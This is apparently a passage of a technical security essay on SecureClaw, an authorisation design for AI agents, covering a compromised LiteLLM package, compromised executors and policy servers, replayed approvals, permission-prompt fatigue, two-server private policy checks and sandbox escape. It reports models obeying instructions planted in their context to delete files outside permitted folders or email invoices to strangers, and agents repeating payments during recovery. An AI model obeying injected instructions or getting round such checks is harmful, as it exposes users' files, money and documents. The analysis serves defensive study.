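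Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while *When security scanners become the weapon*, an analysis by the security company Integrity360, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after publication. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC, which is the safest window to use. The official Docker image was not affected because its developers had specified exact versions of the packages it uses.

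Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. They believe that an attacker compromised Trivy and that the malicious copy read LiteLLM's publishing credentials during a scan. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, kept long-lived passwords in environment variables, and ran every build step in one shared environment. The scanner was therefore part of the trusted computing base of every gateway installed from PyPI, the same kind of risk that Anderson's panel had feared from compilers.

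The second incident came from a programming error in LiteLLM's gateway. The gateway checked each caller's key against a database, but put the key into the query text instead of passing it separately. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208*, someone without a valid key could use this to read, and possibly change, the gateway's database and so reach the credentials the gateway manages.

Dholakia and Jaffer write in *Security Update* that they learned of the flaw through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme and released a fix before publishing the advisory. The security company Sysdig still saw exploitation attempts within about 36 hours of the flaw appearing in a public advisory database, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026).

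The two incidents also call for opposite responses. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked 20 earlier PyPI releases and listed them all as clean. Eight of them contained the database flaw, which the check missed because it looked only for signs of the attack and differences from the published source code. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages, so that someone has time to notice a malicious one. That would help against another compromised scanner, but a gateway owner who waited a week to install the April fix would have been exposed for most of that time. Making an exception for security fixes helps only if the owner can tell a real fix from a malicious release that claims to be one.

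### Limiting the damage

For the trusted components, Ma and Schmid recommend hardening, separate keys, audit logs and independent monitoring.

Separating credentials limits what an attacker can do with a copy of the gateway's secrets. The gateway doesn't need the mail account's password, which only the executor uses, or the key that authenticates approvals. Dholakia and Jaff are applying the same idea to LiteLLM's build system, with isolated environments and credentials that expire quickly. But an attacker who is still inside the gateway can use its existing access to read documents and submit requests. Short-lived credentials don't prevent this, because the gateway keeps receiving new ones. Separate keys also need separate machines, which Ma and Schmid's experiments did not have.

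Another approach is for whoever knows a field to be true to sign it, so that the gateway can pass it on but not change it. For instance, the company's login service could sign Alice's identity and session, and the policy engine and executor could verify the signature. The rule that only the finance team may send invoices would then hold even if the gateway were compromised. However, the attacker could still attach Alice's genuine identity to an email she never asked for, unless a signature also covers the recipient and the document. The runtime can't provide that signature because it is untrusted. Alice could provide it on a device that shows her the actual request, but confirming every email by hand would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

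A valid signature also doesn't make a field suitable for a security decision. Nextcloud Talk reported its users' display names accurately, but OpenClaw mistakenly relied on them even though users could change them. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend using only permanent identifiers assigned by the platform. They also propose checking each request against one policy that covers its whole path, from the model's tool call to the command on the host. Such a check, which OpenClaw lacked, could have stopped its three-fault chain. It would also give one component even more authority, so compromising that component would do more damage.

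Logs can reveal a false request if the attacker cannot edit them. If the executor keeps its own record of every email, Alice can compare it with what she asked for and find the message to Carol, although Carol has read it by then. Logs are worse at revealing theft of documents, because a gateway that copies an invoice makes the same request to the document's source as one that doesn't. The copy still has to leave the machine, so a record of network connections kept elsewhere may show where it went. LiteLLM tells its users to look for traffic to two domains used in the March attack, which works for a known attack but would not identify a new destination as hostile.

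The logs need protection too. Some OpenClaw advisories describe cases in which the software wrote access tokens for Telegram bots into its own logs, exposing them to anyone who could read the logs.

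## What fails when the executor or the policy engine is compromised?

An attacker who controls SecureClaw's executor can send any email or make any payment that the executor's accounts allow, without approval. Only the executor holds credentials for the outside services, and it also runs the eight checks before each action. Ma and Schmid write that authorisation "fails completely" in this case. An attacker who controls the policy engine has to work through an uncompromised executor, which will still carry out forbidden requests because they arrive with valid approvals.

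### A compromised executor

In the payment test described earlier, only the executor's checks stopped the four unauthorised payments. Four hand-made cases don't give a failure rate, and switching off the checks is milder than a takeover because the attacker still had to submit a request. An attacker who controls the executor can pay anyone at any time.

An attacker who controls the executor can also read every document that an action uses. To email the invoice, for example, the executor exchanges the reference ID for the full text. The limits on caller, session and destination don't help if the executor is the component that enforces them. If the protected store releases a document only to a component that presents its ID, documents that no action has used stay hidden, because the attacker can't guess a 128-bit ID. But if the executor has a general password for the store, the attacker can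 read every document in it.

The attacker can probably forge approvals as well, because Ma and Schmid authenticate them with a shared-key tag, and anyone who can verify an approval also has the key needed to make one. Forgery adds little while the attacker is inside the executor, which can already act without approval, but it matters afterwards because each fraudulent payment could carry a valid-looking approval and a copied key stays useful until the owner replaces it. With digital signatures, the executor would hold only a public key, which can verify approvals but not create them.

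### A compromised policy engine

Suppose instead that the attacker controls only the policy engine, and the invoice contains a planted line asking the agent to email the invoice to a stranger. The runtime proposes the email, the gateway describes it accurately, and the policy engine approves it. The executor's checks all pass, because they establish that the policy engine gave permission but not whether it should have, so the executor sends the email.

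An attacker who controls the policy engine is still more restricted than one who controls the executor. The policy engine can't send anything, so another component has to propose each action, though a prompt injection may be enough to make the runtime do it. Each approval also works only once, for one exact request, and an uncompromised executor can keep a record of it. The attacker does learn who is emailing whom and how much they are paying. But the policy engine doesn't receive the text of the invoice, because the request refers to protected documents only by their IDs.

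A requirement for human confirmation may also survive a compromised policy engine. In Ma and Schmid's design, the gateway fills in the request's context, which includes the type of confirmation. The executor can therefore require a person's confirmation whatever the policy engine decides, unless the deployment lets the policy engine set that field.

### A permitted path to a forbidden file

Confinement can also fail when no component is compromised. Theorem 1 assumes that identical requests have identical effects, which can easily be false for requests that use file paths. A path may contain a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location, so a path that appears to stay inside one folder may lead out of it.

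*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested two ways of checking such paths. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as file-management agents on a real directory tree. In the relevant trials, the program around the model held a token that permitted deletions in one temporary folder, and a record placed in the model's context contained a deletion request. The folder contained a symbolic link to a project directory outside it.

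Two checks examined every attempted deletion that named a path. The first normalized the path's text and tested whether it began with the permitted folder. The second followed any links and tested whether the path led inside that folder. Only the second determined whether a deletion was allowed, but Leong also logged what the first would have allowed and compared the files before and after each trial.

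In 36 trials, the record contained a request for a deletion through the link, and the models made 34 attempts. The link-resolving check refused all 34, which the textual check would have allowed. If the textual check had been in control, the attempts would have deleted files outside the folder in 28 of the 36 trials.

Both checks are deterministic, so the split follows from how they work and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. The experiment does show that current models will request such paths when their context contains instructions to do so. It used only one link and did not test hard links, chains of links or a link that changes between the check and the deletion. The first version of this evaluation relied on the textual check, and the paper withdraws several claims from that version. Leong released no code or data, so independent confirmation would be useful.

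Request binding would not have helped, because the path's text is the same at approval and at execution. A better request would identify the file that the path resolves to, and the executor would delete that file without looking up the path again.

Even a perfect path check can't stop unwanted actions that the policy allows. In another 42 trials, the record contained an instruction to delete something inside the permitted folder, and the agent carried it out in 31. The token allowed those deletions, and the check could not detect that the user didn't want them.

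### Routes around the executor

Theorem 1 also assumes that every external action goes through the executor. If somebody left the mail password on the runtime's machine after a test, or the agent's browser is still logged in to the company's webmail, the runtime can send email directly and the executor can't block it. Reference IDs still protect the full invoice, but the attacker can send the summary and anything else in the runtime's memory.

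*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports tests of the system of the same name, which Ma and Schmid had used as a comparison. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did 10,000 attempts through a different client library. In these tests, the executor in front of the tools refused to run anything without a valid approval. The result doesn't carry over to an ordinary mail service, which accepts anyone with the password.

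A separate measure of coverage in Fatmi's paper implies that about 0.07% of attempts in normal operation led to an execution without a valid approval. The paper attributes this to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but it is hard to reconcile with zero successful bypasses. All the figures come from the developer's own tests on one workstation.

Gaps can appear even in a system built to test such controls. Leong's deletion tool checked paths carefully, but the file-listing tool passed the model's path to the operating system without checking the folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made three calls to a code-execution tool that was missing from the list of tools needing permission. The test environment returned a dummy result and ran nothing, but a live system might have run the code.

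Ma and Schmid advise owners to keep an inventory of every interface that can perform external actions. An inventory covers only the interfaces somebody has thought of, so it works best alongside network rules that stop the runtime's machine from reaching the services that carry out those actions.

### One approval, two payments

The executor marks each approval as used, and Theorem 1 needs that mark to survive a crash. Suppose Alice approves a $900 payment to a supplier, and the deployment saves the mark only after paying:

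1. The executor verifies the approval and finds its identifier unused.
2. It instructs the bank, and the bank pays the supplier.
3. The executor crashes before saving the identifier as used.
4. After the restart, the runtime submits the same request and approval, which has not yet expired.
5. The identifier still looks unused, so all the checks pass and the bank pays again.

Saving the mark before contacting the bank prevents the second payment, but if the executor crashes between the two steps, the supplier gets nothing and the approval is used up. After a restart, the executor's record doesn't show whether the bank was instructed before the crash, so the executor has to check with the bank.

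A saved mark can also disappear when somebody restores an older copy of the system. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, got LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, to pay an invoice twice under one approval. The attacker controlled only the service that supplied receipts, not the payment service, and didn't forge an approval. LangGraph saved its state only after the whole payment step finished, so returning to the last saved state erased the record of a payment that had already gone through.

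In SecureClaw, the executor keeps the record of used identifiers, so rolling back the runtime alone would not cause this. Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine could cause it if the executor runs on that machine, as it did in Ma and Schmid's experiments. The time window limits the damage to approvals that are still valid, provided the executor checks the window properly. Leong found that one freshness check accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because the calculated age was negative.

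An agent can repeat an action even without a crash or an attacker. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where agents write code for tasks such as shopping and sending messages. They looked at 143 cases where a block of code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. Thirty led to a harmful recovery, and in 20 of those the agent repeated something it had already done. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a harm rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Nearly all the cases involve the shopping app, and one small model accounts for over half of them, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

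SecureClaw's replay check would miss many of these duplicates because each retry can get a fresh approval, as with the repeated $500 transfer described earlier. Letting the model label its own operations doesn't solve this either. In a 17-case pilot, Trofimov and Novikov detected no reduction in harm, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it retried.

The executor could instead treat two identical requests as one. Fatmi reports no double executions in a million duplicate requests handled this way, although the test covered simultaneous requests, not crashes. But users sometimes want the same action twice. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that matching on content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, but would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 cases. For payments, an invoice number in the request would distinguish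 a genuine second payment from an accidental repeat.

### What the usual remedies achieve

The table compares four common remedies for a takeover of either component. Most work only if something other than the compromised component applies them.

| Remedy | Compromised executor | Compromised policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials for each action | Limits the damage if another component issues them | Limits the damage if the issuer applies its own rules |
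| Second check at the receiving service | Prevents unapproved actions if the service verifies approvals itself | Limits the damage to what the service's own rules allow |
| Two-party approval for irreversible actions | Prevents them only if the receiving service requires both approvals | Prevents them if the second approver is independent and refuses |
| Log that the executor cannot rewrite | Reveals the damage | Reveals the damage |

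The executor could receive a narrow credential, valid for one payment to one supplier, instead of a password for the whole bank account. An attacker who compromised the executor could then misuse only the credentials it currently holds. The bank has to support such credentials, and the component that issues them becomes part of the trusted computing base.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that delegate work to other agents. Each agent can do only what both its parent's authority and its own role permit. Prohibitions accumulate along the chain, and budgets can only shrink. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one step to the next, so an attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain gains at most the resources that agent could affect. The proof assumes that the policy service, enforcement gateway, approval service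 and audit store are all sound, so its limit on damage applies to a compromised agent but does not cover a compromised executor.

If the receiving service verifies the policy engine's signature and keeps its own record of used approvals, a compromised executor can no longer act without permission. The approvals need public-key signatures, because with a shared-key tag the executor could forge an approval that the service would accept. A company can add this check to its own services, but it can't make an outside mail provider do so. Limits at the bank, such as a daily maximum or a list of permitted payees, are easier to get and reduce the loss whether the executor or the policy engine is compromised. These measures don't stop a compromised executor from leaking the documents it handles.

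**Two-party approval.** Requiring approval from both the policy engine and a finance manager helps against a compromised policy engine. But if only the executor checks for the two approvals, an attacker who controls the executor can ignore both. Some banks let a company require two people to release a payment, and that protection survives a compromised executor because the bank enforces it.

Logs can help an auditor detect a compromised executor or policy engine, but only after the money has left. Faramesh links its decision records in a hash chain, in which each record contains a digest of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain. But the log is kept by Faramesh's governor, the component that makes the decisions. An attacker who controls the governor could rebuild the whole chain undetected unless someone else holds a copy of a recent digest. A compromised executor can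 also act without logging anything. The bank's statement is better evidence, because an auditor can check each payment for a matching approval, provided the approvals come from the policy engine's own log and not from the executor. The auditor can find false permissions by running the logged requests through a clean copy of the policy and comparing the decisions.

### The person who clicks "approve"

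SecureClaw can require a person to confirm risky actions, which makes that person part of the trusted computing base. If the policy engine is compromised, that person's refusal may be the only thing that can stop a forbidden request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best recent figures on how often people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

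The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing these prompts with an automated classifier. Still, the decline over a session agrees with older research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites studies in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and did not always understand the requests they were shown.

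The content of prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. User review in those cases had the same weakness as the textual path check, because users could judge only the wording of the request.

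Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. People may review more critically when they are asked less often and the question is easier to understand, but they may also reject a plan because they'd prefer a different one.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 89.6%. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to defeat it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated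 prompts and automated review they can't inspect. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

In the invoice example, these findings support asking Alice only about emails that leave the company and showing her the final address and the actual document. The prompt has to come from a component that the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker controls the executor, no prompt will help, because the executor can send the email without asking her.

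## What do two policy servers protect, and what happens if they collude?

A policy engine that decides alone has to see every request in plain text, which over a year reveals much of what a company's agents do. Ma and Schmid describe an optional version of SecureClaw that replaces the policy engine with two policy servers, which they call evaluators. The servers compute each decision jointly, so that neither sees the request. If they collude by pooling what they see, they can work out the request. A single dishonest server can also falsify the decision, so the second server adds privacy but does not make authorisation safer.

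The gateway and the executor can still read every request, so two policy servers are useful mainly in two cases. One is when someone other than the owner runs the policy service, such as a vendor that checks requests for many companies. The other is when the owner fears that an attacker will break into one policy server and read what passes through it.

### Looking up a rule without revealing which one

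Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client read one entry in a database while hiding from the database's servers which entry it reads. The following example is a simplified illustration of SecureClaw's scheme. The policy is a table of four rules with the values 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means "allow", and each server has a copy. The XOR of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. To read rule 3, the gateway does the following:

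1. It picks a random set of rules, say 1 and 4, and asks server A for their XOR. Both rules are 1, so A answers 0.
2. It adds rule 3 to the set (or removes it, if the set already contains it) and asks server B for the XOR of rules 1, 3 and 4. B answers 1.
3. It takes the XOR of the two answers, 0 and 1, and gets 1. Rules 1 and 4 appear in both answers and cancel out, which leaves the value of rule 3.

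Server A receives a random set, which is equally likely to be any of the 16 possible sets whichever rule the gateway requests. So does server B, because adding or removing rule 3 turns each of the 16 sets into a different one. Neither server can therefore learn from its own query which rule was requested, however much computing power it has. But anyone who sees both queries can tell that they differ only in rule 3. If both servers keep their logs, the queries can still be compared years later, so the privacy of old requests also depends on the operators' future conduct.

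In this simple scheme, each query contains one bit per rule, or about 1.25 kilobytes for ten thousand rules. Larger databases need more compact queries, which two-server schemes can provide efficiently. PIR can also run on a single server, which removes the need to trust two operators not to collude. However, *Private Aggregate Queries to Untrusted Databases* (2024) describes even the fastest single-server schemes as slow to process queries.

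The scheme hides the query but doesn't stop a server from falsifying its answer. Suppose the gateway looks up rule 2, which forbids the action. It asks A about rules 1 and 4, and B about rules 1, 2 and 4. Both answers should be 0, which combine to give 0, a refusal. If B answers 1 instead, the result becomes 1 and the gateway permits the action. *Authenticated private information retrieval* (Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single malicious server can change the result this way in many multi-server schemes.

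Server B can't identify which rule it is changing. If it flipped every answer, it would also block permitted actions, and people would soon notice. But an attacker who controls both B and the runtime can propose a forbidden email and have B flip its answer at that moment. Hiding the query from B doesn't prevent this, because the attacker already knows the request.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose an administrator changes rule 4 from 1 to 0, but the update reaches only server B. In the lookup of rule 2 above, A still answers 0, while B now answers 1, the XOR of 1, 0 and 0. The gateway gets permission for something that both copies of the table forbid. While the copies differ, half of all lookups of rules 1, 2 and 3 return the wrong answer, because the random set includes rule 4 half the time.

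### Computing a decision from shares

Many policies need a calculation as well as a lookup, such as checking whether a payment exceeds a limit. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from inputs that none of them can see. The gateway could split a payment of $4,200 into two shares by giving one server a random number r and the other 4,200 − r, with arithmetic wrapping around at some large number, so that each share looks random on its own. Each server can add hidden numbers by adding its own shares of them, but to compare a hidden number with a limit, the servers must exchange messages that reveal nothing about the number.

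At the end, each server holds a share of the decision. In the simplest case, each share is one bit, and the XOR of the two bits is 1 for "allow". In SecureClaw, each server attaches an authentication tag that ties its share to the request's digest. The executor verifies both tags and combines the shares.

Seven of the attacks in Ma and Schmid's bypass suite concern these shares. In four, a share had a damaged tag, the wrong version number, another server's identity or a partner from a different request. In the other three, the attacker left out one share, both shares or the policy entries. SecureClaw refused all seven, but none tested a share that a server had computed wrongly but tagged correctly.

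Hiding the request from the policy servers also removes a possible check on the gateway. A single policy engine can compute the digest of the request it judged, which stops a compromised gateway from substituting another request's digest. Neither policy server can do this alone, and Ma and Schmid don't describe a step in which the servers compute the digest jointly. The servers also can't keep readable logs of what they approved, so an auditor would need records from the gateway or the executor.

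### What Theorem 5 guarantees

Ma and Schmid's Theorem 5 concerns what one policy server can learn from one query. The proof imagines an attacker who picks two possible actions. The gateway processes one of them, chosen at random, exactly once. The attacker then sees everything that one server saw and has to say which action it was. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The two-server PIR scheme is secure against a single server.
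2. The MPC protocol is secure against honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see.
3. The two policy servers do not collude.
4. The messages have a fixed shape and reveal no more than a declared list of leaked information.

Under these assumptions, each server has a matching simulator, an efficient program that receives only the declared leakage and produces an imitation of the server's view. No efficient test can distinguish the imitation from the real view of a single query. The server therefore learns nothing useful about the request beyond the leakage, which consists of:

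- for the lookup, the type of PIR service, which database it used, the padded size of the batch and the public size of the table;
- for the calculation, which policy program ran, the general shape of its circuit and the size of the batch;
- whether the action needs a person's confirmation, and roughly what kind;
- the approximate time and the fixed message schedule.

The theorem applies only to two actions with the same leakage, so it doesn't guarantee that differences on the leakage list stay hidden. If a deployment uses the same program for all emails, a server can't tell an email to Ben from one to Carol. But if payments use a different program, the server can tell a payment from an email.

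The theorem's limit to a single query also matters, because real policy servers handle requests all day. Ma and Schmid set this limit deliberately and claim nothing about long records. A server that knows roughly when each request arrived and which program handled it could notice that payments cluster at the end of the month or that a department has stopped sending invoices. The digests look random to a server without the gateway's key, but identical requests in the same session have the same digest, so a server that kept the digests could recognise a repeated request without knowing what it was.

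### One bad server is enough to falsify a decision

Theorem 5 covers only privacy. Authorisation depends on whether the servers compute correctly, so the two guarantees fail in different circumstances. In the table, "malicious" means that a server may depart from the protocol in any way.

| Policy servers | Privacy of the request | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| One is curious, and both follow the protocol | Holds for a single query, apart from the listed leakage | Holds |
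| One is malicious | Theorem 5 no longer applies | No longer guaranteed |
| Both follow the protocol but pool what they see | Lost | Holds, because both still compute correctly |
| Both are malicious | Lost | Lost |

Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a malicious server can send a wrongly computed share with a valid tag, even when the other server is honest. The tag shows which server sent the share but not whether the server computed it correctly. If the correct decision is to refuse, the two one-bit shares are equal, so a malicious server can make the executor read the result as "allow" by flipping its own bit.

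The two servers are therefore not independent votes. An honest server's share means nothing on its own, so the executor has no separate refusal to act on. For authorisation, replacing one policy engine with these two servers adds a point of failure, because compromising either server can produce a false approval.

A malicious server can also block every action that needs approval just by not responding, because the executor refuses any request that lacks a share. An ordinary outage of either server has the same effect. If each server is available 99% of the time and their failures are independent, both are available only about 98% of the time.

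### Detecting a wrong answer

Cryptographers have long known how to deal with malicious servers, with some overhead. Colombo and colleagues designed private information retrieval (PIR) schemes in which the client either gets the authentic entry or rejects the answer, provided at least one server is honest. For simple lookups, each server computes a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single root hash that depends on every entry in the database. The client stops if the two servers send different roots. Otherwise it retrieves the entry and a proof linking it to the root.

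In the four-rule example, the proof would expose B's flipped answer, and the mismatched roots would expose the outdated table. The method multiplied computation by less than 2.7 and bandwidth by less than 1.8. On a directory of 3.5 million encryption keys, it raised lookup time from 1.10 to 1.11 seconds.

A simpler fix would be for the policy's author to sign every rule, but this can damage privacy. In a selective-failure attack, a malicious server corrupts only the entry it suspects the client wants, then watches whether the client rejects the result. A rejection confirms the guess. In a two-server scheme, a server can usually only flip bits in its answer without knowing which entry they affect. Even so, Colombo and colleagues warn that some signature schemes would let it choose flips that keep the signature valid for one guessed entry and break it for all others. The server could then learn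 something about Alice's request from whether the email goes out.

Even if SecureClaw protected the lookup, a server could still falsify the calculation that follows. MPC protocols that resist malicious parties attach a check to the hidden data itself. A simple version uses a secret random number α. The servers compute shares of the result v and of α × v, and the receiver checks that the second value is α times the first. A server that adds an error e to v would have to add α × e to the second value to pass the check. If there are 2^64 possible values of α, a server that doesn't know α has about a 1 in 2^64 chance of guessing the right correction. SecureClaw's tags are weaker because they only protect the share after the server has computed it.

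Colombo and colleagues used this kind of check for queries that count or add up matching entries. It increased the median time and bandwidth of those queries by less than 2%, although the queries themselves took at least 350 times as much computation as simple lookups. These figures show that resistance to malicious servers can add little overhead, but they can't be used to predict SecureClaw's overhead because its policy programs do different work.

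With only two servers, a detected error leads to a refusal because the client cannot tell which server was wrong. To continue safely despite a malicious server, a protocol generally needs an honest majority, so at least three servers. Refusal is the safe outcome for a policy decision, but it stops the agent's work.

### Shared decisions and independent approvals

A deployment could instead send the whole request to two separate policy engines and have the executor require approval from both. One malicious engine could not authorise a forbidden payment, because the other would refuse. But each engine would see every request in plain text.

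| Design | Servers an attacker must control to read a request | Servers an attacker must control to get a false approval |
|---|---|---|
| One policy engine | The only one | The only one |
| Two independent approvals | Either one | Both |
| SecureClaw's two policy servers | Both, if they follow the protocol | Either one |
| Two servers with a protocol secure against malicious parties | Both | Both |

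Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling each server, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker can get a false approval is then 1% with one policy engine, about 2% with SecureClaw's two policy servers and 0.01% with either of the other designs. The 0.01% figure is optimistic, because two servers with the same software or the same administrator are likely to be compromised together.

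A company that runs its own policy service has little reason to hide requests from itself, so independent approvals would suit it better, especially for payments. If an outside vendor runs the policy service, a protocol secure against malicious parties is better. SecureClaw's published version fits a narrower case, where the owner trusts the operators to compute honestly but worries that one of them might read the requests.

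### The cost in time

A policy check with two servers took Ma and Schmid's system about 149 milliseconds on average, against 15 with an ordinary policy engine, and the slowest 5% of checks took at least 167 and 32 milliseconds respectively. An agent that makes 20 checks during a task would therefore wait about 2.7 seconds longer in total, which is tolerable next to the time that its calls to the language model take. (The same measurements include an average of 0.2 milliseconds for a control run with policy evaluation and the executor switched off. It is not the time that the executor's checks take.)

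Both servers ran on the same workstation, so the experiments did not test the separation that privacy depends on, and the figures leave out network delays. Servers belonging to different organisations would have to exchange messages over the internet during the MPC stage. If a decision took ten exchanges of 20 milliseconds each, that would add 200 milliseconds, more than the whole local check takes.

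### What makes non-collusion credible?

A protocol can't prevent two operators from sharing information outside it. In *Retrieve-Compute PIR and Its Applications*, Applebaum and Shechter (2026) consider the assumption that servers won't collude difficult to justify in practice. They describe a data owner who rents two cloud servers and offers clients private access to a database. The clients have to trust that the software contains no hidden channel between the servers and that the owner can't log what happens on both. They argue that it seems almost paradoxical to rely on one untrusted party to set up two parties that won't collude.

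The same objection applies to a vendor that runs both policy servers for its customers. It has less force if the agent's owner picks two unrelated operators, because the owner is the one whose requests need protecting. Several kinds of separation make collusion less likely, and each deals with a different threat:

- **Operators.** With two organisations, a dishonest employee of one can't read both servers' queries.
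- **Administrators.** With separate accounts and keys, one stolen password doesn't open both servers.
- **Software.** Separately written and built programs are less likely to share a bug or a malicious package. If both servers had installed the malicious LiteLLM release, for instance, the attackers could have reached both without either operator's cooperation.
- **Hosting.** With different cloud providers, neither provider can inspect both machines.
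- **Jurisdictions.** With operators in different countries, a single court order is less likely to reach both.

Operators can also break the assumption by accident. If both send detailed error logs to the same monitoring company, that company may be able to compare the two halves of every query. An owner therefore has to ask about suppliers and backups as well as who runs the servers.

Private telemetry is the best practical evidence that two organisations can run such a system. Software companies want statistics about how people use their products, but they don't need each person's data. The user's device therefore splits each measurement into shares for two organisations, which add up their shares separately and release only the total. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, states that neither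 server sees any individual measurement as long as at least one of them follows the protocol.

ISRG, the non-profit organisation behind the telemetry service Divvi Up, built an earlier version in 2020 to measure how well Covid-19 exposure-notification apps worked. That version processed more than 12 billion metrics. In October 2023, Divvi Up announced that it would handle telemetry for the Firefox browser. Geoghegan and Jones (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, report more than three years of continuous operation and 4.5 billion reports, with bursts of 450 million a week. They estimate that running one of the two servers costs about $2,000 a month at 100 million reports a week, or roughly $5 per million reports.

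So a second operator need not be expensive, at least for simple statistics. But both operators might rent machines from the same cloud provider, which would then host both halves of the data. Divvi Up has described running its service on Google's cloud, and Geoghegan and Jones base their cost estimate on a server at Amazon.

Years of smooth operation don't show that nobody colluded, because two operators who secretly compared their data would still produce correct totals. Authorisation is also more demanding than telemetry, because an agent needs each decision before it can act, while telemetry servers can wait for a large batch of reports. A telemetry server that falsified its share could distort a usage statistic, but a SecureClaw policy server that did so could release a payment. The checks that Geoghegan and Jones describe protect the totals against malicious clients, but not against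 malicious servers. Telemetry is therefore good evidence that the privacy side of SecureClaw's design is practical, but it doesn't support the authorisation side.

Financial incentives might discourage some collusion. *Private Aggregate Queries to Untrusted Databases* cites work that models collusion as a game and adds retaliation, so that colluding becomes a bad strategy for each server. This could deter two companies that care about their profits, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has broken into both, since the attacker doesn't bear the penalty.

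Applebaum and Shechter propose making one of the servers too simple to collude easily. This server stores a publicly encoded copy of the database and only returns the entries that clients request, so it could be an ordinary file-hosting service. The database owner runs the other server and, if the first is hosted on a service such as GitHub, could not see which files clients fetch. The host can still see those requests, so clients have to trust it not to pass them on.

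The idea doesn't transfer easily to an agent's policy. The company would have to give the host an encoded copy of its rules, which could reveal who may pay whom and up to what amount. A server that only returns entries also can't take part in the joint calculation, so it could replace the lookup but not the rest of the decision. Applebaum and Shechter regard their construction as mainly theoretical for now, because the storage it needs grows very quickly as the messages get shorter.

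## What fails when the agent escapes the operating-system sandbox?

An agent that escapes its sandbox can reach whatever else is on the machine, so the damage depends mostly on what is stored or running there. If SecureClaw's gateway, keys and executor are on the same machine as the runtime, every guarantee covered so far may fail at once. If they are on other machines and the agent's machine holds no credentials, the attacker gains little more than control of the runtime, and SecureClaw's core guarantees are designed to hold even then.

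In most of the recent cases, the sandbox enforced its rules and the agent escaped through something those rules permitted, such as writing a file or contacting a package server.

### What each layer depends on

A sandbox usually limits both the process and its network connections. On Linux, namespaces give a process its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. A system-call filter restricts which requests the process can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux tool Bubblewrap sets up these restrictions, and macOS has a built-in equivalent called Seatbelt. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, also use namespaces.

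The host's kernel enforces all of these rules and also handles the sandboxed process's system calls. Docker's default filter for containers blocks only about 44 kinds of call, so a hostile process can look for flaws in the kernel code that handles the others. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run its agents, describes two ways to expose less of the host.

gVisor is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel and answers most system calls itself. An attacker has to break gVisor first and even then has only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete kernel of its own, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly endanger the host. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because the hypervisor (the program that runs them) and the code that imitates their hardware can have flaws too.

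| Layer | What has to be sound | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces, system-call filters, Seatbelt, ordinary containers | The host's kernel | Low |
| gVisor | gVisor, and the part of the host's kernel it still uses | Almost none for pure computation, but simple system calls take about twice as long and heavy file work up to 10–200 times as long |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the imitated hardware | High in general, though Firecracker, a minimal version, starts in under 125 milliseconds |
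| Egress proxy | Its settings, and a network that blocks every other route | Somebody has to maintain the list of permitted sites |

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that forwards the agent's traffic only to permitted sites. Some programs ignore the usual proxy settings and connect directly, so the network has to block direct connections. The proxy also needs a reliable way to tell where traffic is going. Anthropic's sandbox tool checks the site name supplied by the program inside and, by default, doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a hostile program can potentially give a permitted name and reach a different server. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but it can also read everything the agent sends and receives, much as SecureClaw's gateway can.

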